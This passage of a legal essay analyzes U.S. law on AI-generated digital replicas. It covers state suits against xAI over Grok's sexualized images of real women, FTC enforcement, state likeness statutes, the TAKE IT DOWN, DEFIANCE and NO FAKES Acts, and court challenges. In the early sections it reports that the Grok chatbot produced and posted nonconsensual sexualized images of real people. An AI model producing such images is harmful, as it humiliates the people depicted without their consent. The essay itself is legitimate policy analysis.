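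More than two dozen attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter that month. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, they wanted xAI to end Grok's ability to make such images, remove the existing ones, take action against the users responsible, and add a setting that would let people on X stop Grok from editing their content. The signatories included Republicans from Utah, Idaho and Kansas and Democrats from New York and Illinois.

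In March the City of Baltimore (2026) sued under its own consumer-protection ordinance, seeking civil penalties, refunds and a change in xAI's practices. Virginia and Oregon filed the first state suits on November 23, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). California had therefore not sued after ten months of investigation, and no state has yet won a judgment or settlement over Grok.

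Virginia's case relies largely on what the companies told the public. In January X announced changes that were supposed to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that the announcement was misleading because users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent". The complaint also alleges that limiting image-making to paying users simply made generating such images profitable.

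This is a way to avoid the obstacles that private plaintiffs face. The state does not need to show that xAI used a woman's identity for advertising. Section 230 should also be less of a problem, since the claim is about the company's own statements.

The theory is weak because it protects people who believed the promises, and a woman in one of the pictures may never have read them. The state wants $2,500 for each willful violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted a single misleading announcement, the penalty would be trivial for a company of SpaceX's size, but it could run into the millions if the court counted every Virginian who relied on the announcement.

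*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company denies neglecting the problem. The company says that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, that it closes accounts and notifies the police, and that the people who make the images should be prosecuted. A court may accept that a developer cannot foresee every form of misuse, but that would not excuse a false statement about safeguards.

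Smaller operators have settled sooner. In 2025 Briver LLC, which had run websites for making fake nudes, agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties to settle a suit by San Francisco's city attorney. Prosecutors can also seize websites. CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites* reports that Alvin Bragg's office seized sites carrying celebrity deepfakes. A seizure removes the material even when the owner is abroad or unknown, but the owner can often open another site under a new name.

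### New York's wider powers

A law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 expanded the powers of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, when it took effect in February 2026. She could already sue over deceptive practices and can now also sue over unfair and abusive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect their own interests.

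The attorney general also no longer has to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers. Private plaintiffs still do, and that requirement defeated the models who sued strip clubs for using their photographs. The attorney general could argue that selling sexualized replicas of real women injures those women, who bought nothing and cannot avoid the injury.

New York's definition of unfairness closely follows the federal one, so the state could bring the kind of case the FTC has turned away from. The FTC faulted the Rytr complaint for failing to show any likely injury and for ignoring the benefits of a writing tool. James could answer the first point more easily in a case about voice clones, because victims have lost money and can testify. The second point would be harder to answer, so she would probably do better to challenge a missing safeguard, such as a check for the speaker's consent,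 than the sale of cloning software in general.

### Staff, budgets and the choice of cases

The FTC is small for its job. For the 2026 budget year it asked Congress for about $384 million, roughly $42 million less than the year before, and planned for about 1,100 staff, who also enforce antitrust law. The imposter reports from 2025 come to about 900 for each of those employees. The $70 million recovered under the impersonation rule in a little over two years is about 2% of the losses people reported for 2025 alone.

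An agency can still do some good without pursuing every report, since one case can stop a scheme with thousands of victims. The FTC told the Senate that complaints about unwanted calls had fallen by more than 52% since 2021, and attributed much of the drop to its enforcement. Part of the drop may have come from scammers moving to text messages and social media. Reported losses to impostors nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, so enforcement is probably not deterring them.

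Because agencies have limited staff, they tend to pursue defendants with a known address, many victims and enough money to repay them, rather than a scam in which a single cloned voice cost one family $9,000. Publicity also affects which cases they choose. The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on investigations by journalists, who had written about Grok for months. An unknown teacher whose replica sells diet pills is unlikely to attract that attention, although a hundred similar complaints about the same seller might.

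States with limited budgets can hire private lawyers to help them pursue companies as large as SpaceX. Virginia and Oregon have both hired the firm of Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. If a state pays such a firm from the money recovered, though, the firm gains more from a large penalty than from a better safeguard, and officials have to watch for that incentive.

### Relying on the government

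Supporters of public enforcement can point to several obstacles that private plaintiffs face and agencies do not. An agency can demand documents before it sues, so it can learn how a company made a voice without first defeating a motion to dismiss. It never agreed to X's terms of service, so the Texas clause does not bind it. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer, and the same reasoning should apply to a state. An agency can also ask a court to order a company to change its product for everyone, whereas an individual plaintiff usually settles for a payment and the removal of one picture.

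The person imitated still gets little from these cases. Refunds go to people who paid, so an actor whose clone was used to sell insurance would not receive one. Some statutes let courts compensate other losses, but agencies have mostly sought refunds for buyers and penalties for the government. The actor might benefit from an order that stops the seller, and perhaps from findings that help in his own later lawsuit, as the FCC's findings helped the New Hampshire voters.

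Victims also cannot count on FTC policy lasting. The FTC approved the Rytr order in December 2024 over the objections of two Republican commissioners. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the commission canceled the order a year later, when only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans. President Trump had fired the two Democrats in March 2025. The 2025 commission's reading of the law may well be correct, but companies and victims cannot assume that it will survive the next election. Private claims are less exposed to such changes, because a plaintiff with a valid claim does not need an official's agreement to sue.

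Having many enforcers reduces this risk. While the FTC was narrowing its approach to AI tools, Republican and Democratic states were writing to xAI, and New York was expanding its attorney general's powers. This protection depends on Congress not preempting state law. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a federal law that would preempt state rules on the risks of AI. General consumer-protection statutes, like those behind the Virginia and Oregon suits, would probably be harder to preempt than AI-specific laws, though a company facing either kind would have reason to argue that it is preempted.

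## New statutes on digital replicas

Victims and agencies mostly rely on laws older than generative AI. In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that these laws do not adequately protect people from digital replicas, because state laws are inconsistent and each federal law is too narrow. It asked Congress to create a new federal right.

Under the Office's proposal, everyone would have the right, famous or not. A person would violate it by distributing a replica to the public while knowing that the person depicted had not authorized it, whether or not anyone made money. Making a replica for private use would stay legal. People could license their replicas but could not sell the right itself. Section 230 would not shield platforms, though a platform that promptly removed a replica after notice would avoid liability. The Office did not want to protect artistic style, and it wanted states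 to be free to go further than Congress.

Congress has not adopted this proposal. It has passed a narrower law on intimate images, and many states have written laws of their own.

### State laws on voices and likenesses

Tennessee passed its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act before the Office reported, and the Act took effect in July 2024. It defines a voice to include a simulation of it, so a Tennessee plaintiff does not have to establish that a clone counts as the plaintiff's own voice, a question California's courts have left open.

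The Act also drops the commercial-use requirement for some claims. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize it, can be liable. A neighbor who posts a cruel recording for free would probably be liable in Tennessee, unless a court treated the recording as protected comment or parody.

Tennessee's most unusual provision makes a company liable if it supplies software whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorization. An app sold as a way to sing in a particular star's voice fits that description. A general voice generator probably doesn't, because its owner can point to customers who clone their own voices. In the most prominent test of the Act so far, the owners of Elvis Presley's rights have sued Suno. The provision fits Suno poorly because Suno's main function is to write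 songs, so the owners may do better with their claim that Suno itself makes Presley's voice available.

The ELVIS Act lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract to it, which helps singers who have a label but cannot afford a lawyer. An impersonated schoolteacher has no label to sue for her, and because the Act sets no minimum award, she would have to prove her losses.

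| Law | Whom it protects | What it covers | Toolmakers | Minimum award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone | Commercial use, or knowingly making an unauthorized voice or likeness public | Liable if unauthorized copying is the tool's primary purpose | None |
| Illinois, 2025 amendment | Anyone | Distributing a recording or video known to contain an unauthorized replica | Liable if they knowingly help a violation | $1,000 |
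| California, 2025 amendment | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Replicas in films, shows and recordings | Not covered | $10,000 |
| New York, section 52-c | Anyone depicted | Sexually explicit fakes | Not covered | None |

Illinois's amended publicity statute comes closest to what the Copyright Office wanted. It covers people who are not famous, requires actual knowledge, and applies to someone who helps another person violate it after learning of the violation. That last rule resembles the trademark rule in *Tiffany v. eBay*, but the victim does not need a trademark.

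California's amendment closed the gap for audiovisual works that George Carlin's estate had faced. Living people still depend on section 3344 and the common law. But since January 2026, if a California judge orders someone to stop using a person's identity, the material should normally come down within two business days.

California, New York and Illinois have also restricted contracts for digital replicas. In general, a term that allows a replica to replace a performer's own work does not bind her if the contract failed to give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and she had neither a lawyer nor a union. These laws would have helped Lehrman and Sage little, since their buyers promised not to reuse the recordings and allegedly broke that promise.

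A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", a term that covers only figures nobody would recognize as a real performer. The law therefore does not apply when an advertiser clones a real performer, even if the advertiser ignores the older law that requires the performer's consent.

No court appears to have reached a final judgment under the Tennessee, Illinois or California provisions. The early suits have mostly involved musicians and music companies, as expected given that the recording industry promoted these laws.

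Other states have turned to criminal law. New Hampshire, where the fake Biden calls went out, made it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or extort, or to cause financial or reputational harm. It also gave the person depicted a right to sue. New Jersey also adopted both criminal penalties and a right to sue in 2025, with up to five years in prison for making deceptive media to further certain other crimes. Pennsylvania and Washington passed criminal laws the same year.

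The new digital replica statutes cover victims whom the publicity statutes leave out. In New Hampshire, a person has a claim against a neighbor who impersonates them, even if the neighbor sells nothing. A son whose cloned voice a scammer used to frighten his father may also have a claim, but he must still find the scammer.

### Intimate images

Lawmakers have agreed most easily on sexual images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on May 19, 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its criminal ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect immediately. The act gave platforms a year to prepare.

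Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to let people request the removal of such images, and to take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that the duty can apply to websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user content. The rule would have given Jane Doe in the Grok case, whose picture stayed up until the third day, a firm deadline to cite.

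She could not have sued the platform for breaching its duty, because only the FTC can enforce it. The agency wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, shortly before the deadline, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to that website if the platform doesn't respond within 48 hours.

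The FTC has also sent warnings to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies face the same civil penalties as those that break an FTC rule. The stated violation was only that they had no process for victims to request removal, although their business is producing the images. The FTC said in the letters that it had made no formal finding against the recipients. There is no public sign that it has sued anyone under the Act yet.

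The Act also limits intimate images to those that show nudity or sexually explicit conduct of the kinds it lists. Many of the photographs Grok altered show women in transparent or tiny bikinis, and some of those pictures are probably outside the Act, however humiliating they are.

Prosecutors can also remove material by seizing websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized sites that had published fake sexual images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure does not compensate the victims, though.

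A victim seeking compensation has to sue under section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 2022. She can sue someone who disclosed an intimate image of her without her consent if the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus her lawyers' fees, and the judge can let her use a pseudonym. These terms are far more favorable to victims than those of any publicity statute.

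Congress wrote section 6851 with real photographs in mind and did not mention synthetic ones. The section protects images of certain body parts "of an identifiable individual", and a defendant can argue that a generated body is not the body of any real person. A victim could answer that viewers see one woman with a recognizable face. That argument is reasonable, but testing it in court would be expensive, and she might lose.

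The DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act) would remove that risk by extending the 2022 claim to people harmed by the production, disclosure or solicitation of intimate digital forgeries (Digital Policy Alert, *Senate passed Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-consensual Edits Act of 2025*). Damages would start at $150,000 and rise if the fake was retaliatory or led to sexual harassment or assault (The Washington Times, 2026). Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* gives the maximum as $250,000 and the time limit for suing as ten years.

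With damages of $150,000 and one-way fee-shifting, many victims could afford to sue a defendant who can pay, but a high-school classmate usually can't. The bill would not make platforms liable for hosting the images, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a company like xAI as the producer of an image that its model made at a user's request.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, amid what Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) describes as a widening uproar over the pictures on X. An earlier version passed the Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House. Riverfront Times reports that the House had still not voted six months after the January vote, and there is no sign that it has voted since.

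### Challenges to the state laws

Judges have been much less receptive to laws about political replicas. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her qualifications. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and California soon enacted two new election laws.

The first law, AB 2839, let candidates, officials and recipients sue over materially deceptive content about a candidate near an election. It allowed satire only with a prominent label. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law before the election, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025.

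Mendez starts from the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*, which held that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. A law that restricts speech because of its content must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose, and California could instead have relied on defamation law or on opponents to answer the videos. The objection to labels is also persuasive, since a disclaimer as large as the largest text on a short video can ruin the joke.

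The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X joined the challenge, and Mendez ruled that section 230 displaced AB 2655 because the law would hold platforms responsible for what their users post. He did not need to decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

This second ruling shows other states that a constitutional rule on replicas can still be unenforceable against platforms that only host them. The intellectual-property exception may let some courts apply some publicity statutes to those platforms, but election laws do not appear to qualify for it in any court.

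X sued Minnesota in April 2025 over a 2023 law that makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of a candidate close to an election, without the candidate's consent and with intent to injure the candidate or influence the result. X argued that the law was vague, violated the First Amendment and conflicted with section 230, and that a platform facing criminal penalties would delete anything doubtful. Platforms have this incentive because they could be prosecuted for leaving up an unlawful video but risk little by removing a lawful one.

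Kohls and a state legislator had challenged the same Minnesota law, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. That decision did little to settle whether the law is valid, because the judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for an emergency order.

In the newest case, xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law that prohibits "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, thinks people should shun companies that sell such apps, and should shun xAI over Grok, but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A law is unconstitutionally overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it can lawfully prohibit.

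xAI's objection is stronger against a ban on a tool than against a ban on an image. A rule against publishing a fake nude of a woman who did not consent concerns one injury to one person. A rule against software that can create nudity may also cover an artist working with a paid model, or an adult altering his own photograph. Minnesota could reply that a woman whose picture is already circulating gets little from suing its maker, and that stopping the tool is the only protection that comes in time. That is a good reason to regulate these tools, and it would support a narrower law that requires a check for consent.

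### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would do most of what the Copyright Office asked for. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the May 2026 version is the fourth in about three years, after a 2023 draft and bills in 2024 and 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended and approved it on June 18. The provisions described below are from the amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

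The bill would give every individual a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It defines a replica as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual, in a work where the individual did not perform or where someone has fundamentally changed their performance. The definition does not cover style or human mimics like the singer in *Midler*.

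Nobody could transfer the right during their lifetime. The committee added that this includes transfers through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order, which addresses much of Rothman's concern about people losing their own identity. A license could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license could last at most five years, would end when the minor turned 18 and would need court approval. Union agreements that address replicas would be exempt from these limits.

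One provision considerably weakens the time limit by letting works that contain a licensed replica stay in use, on the license's terms, after the license ends. After ten years, an actor could stop new replicas but probably could not stop old advertisements from running.

The right would last for ten years after the person's death, and heirs could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept using the voice or likeness publicly. After the committee's changes, an old recording that is still on sale counts as such use. Heirs of a singer whose songs remain on streaming services could therefore renew just by filing a notice.

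### Who would be liable

The bill would make a person liable for making an unauthorized replica available to the public if they had actual knowledge that it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided that knowledge. It does not require commercial use, so the neighbor's victim would have a claim in every state. The father who paid fake bail money would not, since the right belongs to the person imitated. His son probably would not either, because the bill's wording concerns replicas shown or sent to the public, and the scammer made a private call. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the bill partly as a measure against scammers, but the bill would help much more against fake advertisements than against fake phone calls.

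A tool's supplier would be liable only if the tool is primarily designed to replicate one or more "specifically identified" people without authorization, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Other software suppliers would get a safe harbor. Liability would be narrower than under Tennessee's rule. A nudify app works on any photograph, so its owner could argue that it targets nobody specific, and the supplier of a voice generator that accepts any recording would almost certainly not be liable.

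Grok would be a harder case because the bill does not clearly resolve whether xAI only supplied a service. xAI could say that it did, but a victim could answer that Grok itself posted the picture, which is a public display by xAI and so a separate violation.

The committee's amendment also narrows liability when a work coincidentally resembles someone who is not famous, according to PYMNTS, a payments news outlet. This defense is unavailable if the person is publicly recognized and their voice or likeness has commercial value. Coincidence would therefore not be a defense against David Greene, who is well known and whose voice has commercial value, even if Google is right that NotebookLM's voice came from a hired actor. Google would have to argue that listeners hear its actor and not Greene, or that it never had the required knowledge. The bill would be better if it expressly protected such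 an actor.

### Notices, counter-notices and subpoenas

Platforms that mainly host users' uploads would be liable only after a proper notice or court order, or if they deliberately avoided receiving one. They would have to remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible and block later uploads that match its digital fingerprint, an identifier unique to one piece of material. If someone changed the file enough to alter its fingerprint, the match would presumably fail, and the victim would have to send another notice.

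The bill would count as an intellectual-property law under section 230. Because the right it creates would be federal, this would end the disagreement between the Ninth and Third Circuits for this claim.

The bill would let a user whose video is taken down file a counter-notice, which earlier versions did not allow. The user would have to give a name, address and phone number, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, explain why, agree to a federal court's jurisdiction, and sign on paper in front of a notary. The person who demanded the removal could sign electronically. If nobody sues, the platform may restore the video after at least 14 days. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes restoration as automatic, but the bill's text leaves the choice to the platform.

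Anyone who sends a false notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000, and someone who never considered in good faith whether the video was satire or news would be treated as having lied. This rule is stricter than copyright law's and should discourage companies from sending thousands of automated notices, but it might also deter ordinary victims who aren't sure whether a clip qualifies as parody.

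The bill would also give victims the quick subpoena that copyright owners have, which a court clerk issues before any judge applies the *Dendrite* test. A woman whose friend took the photograph could use it to identify the person who altered the image, which copyright law doesn't let her do. A politician could also use it to identify an anonymous satirist by swearing that the satirist's video is an unauthorized replica. The $25,000 penalty would give the satirist some protection, but only after their identity was revealed.

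As under copyright law, a victim who learned only an IP address might still need to file an ordinary lawsuit, because the bill's definition of an online service excludes internet providers unless they choose to register with the Copyright Office.

### Money and state law

The winner could recover her losses and the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that is higher:

| Defendant | Fixed sum for publishing a replica |
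|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

A losing defendant would always pay the plaintiff's lawyers, but a losing plaintiff would pay the defendant's only if she had sued in bad faith. For the voice actor whose suit would cost $100,000, a single fake advertisement would still not justify suing, though three different ones barely would. Against the neighbor, $5,000 is little more than a small-claims award, and a lawyer would take the case only for the court-awarded fees.

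She would also have three years to sue from the time she discovered the fake or should have discovered it. This may be the bill's most useful change for New Yorkers, who now have one year from publication.

The federal claim would preempt state claims over replicas in expressive works, with large exceptions. State laws in existence on January 2, 2025, would remain in force, as would state statutes on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. The cutoff date protects the ELVIS Act and the Illinois and California amendments, which had all taken effect by January 1. Parts of laws that states passed later could be preempted. The Copyright Office had preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed at any time.

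### The dispute over NO FAKES

Record companies and performers want a single national right because a fake song crosses state lines immediately. A Senate hearing in May 2025 was largely about an earlier version of the bill, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. The country singer Martina McBride and a representative of YouTube testified in favor. Mitch Glazier, who heads the record companies' trade association, told IPWatchdog that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes (*Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), but that is weak evidence of support for this bill.

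Opponents of the NO FAKES Act include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues on behalf of the Foundation that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of replicas. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) adds that it would make lawful commentary easier to suppress.

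Supporters answer that the bill already exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, except where the replica is sexually explicit. Those exemptions would help at trial, but most disputes would end with the platform's decision to remove the material or leave it up. Under the bill, a platform owes the maker nothing for removing a parody, but owes at least $25,000 if it leaves up a replica it wrongly judged to be exempt. The bill reduces this risk for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was parody, as could happen with realistic political satire. Extending the relief to platforms that reasonably believed an exception applied would meet much of the criticism with little harm to victims.

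Copyright law has had a similar system for nearly 30 years, and the Supreme Court held in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that copyright's built-in limits, such as fair use, generally satisfy the First Amendment. Defenders of NO FAKES can argue that its exceptions do too. The analogy is imperfect because copyright lets anyone discuss the facts in a book in new words, while a satirist who may not use a senator's likeness loses the point of the sketch. Critics can also object that labeling a video as AI-generated would be no defense under the bill. That rule makes sense for a fake pill advertisement but could hurt a satirist who relies on a label to show that nobody was deceived.

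Senators raised these worries at the June vote. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt had First Amendment concerns, while Democrat Alex Padilla commented on the burden on platforms. The committee still approved the bill unanimously. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) places the vote among broader efforts on children's online safety.

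On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill without a formal vote, a procedure any senator can block, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico, he asked whether the bill could make some of the AI videos President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, unlawful. Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

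### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Blackburn and Cruz disagree partly about whether states should regulate AI at all. In 2025 they negotiated a five-year pause on state AI laws, with an exception for laws like Tennessee's. Blackburn withdrew her support because she thought the exception too weak, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so the states' replica laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

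Raw Story reports that negotiators also tried in 2026 to combine NO FAKES with children's online safety measures and a federal limit on state AI laws, and that Cruz did not help broker the deal. Such a package could make victims better or worse off, depending on how it treated the state laws that NO FAKES alone would leave in force.

Neither chamber is known to have voted on NO FAKES since Cruz's objection. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June, according to Donaldson. NO FAKES and the DEFIANCE Act will both lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the House and Senate pass them first.
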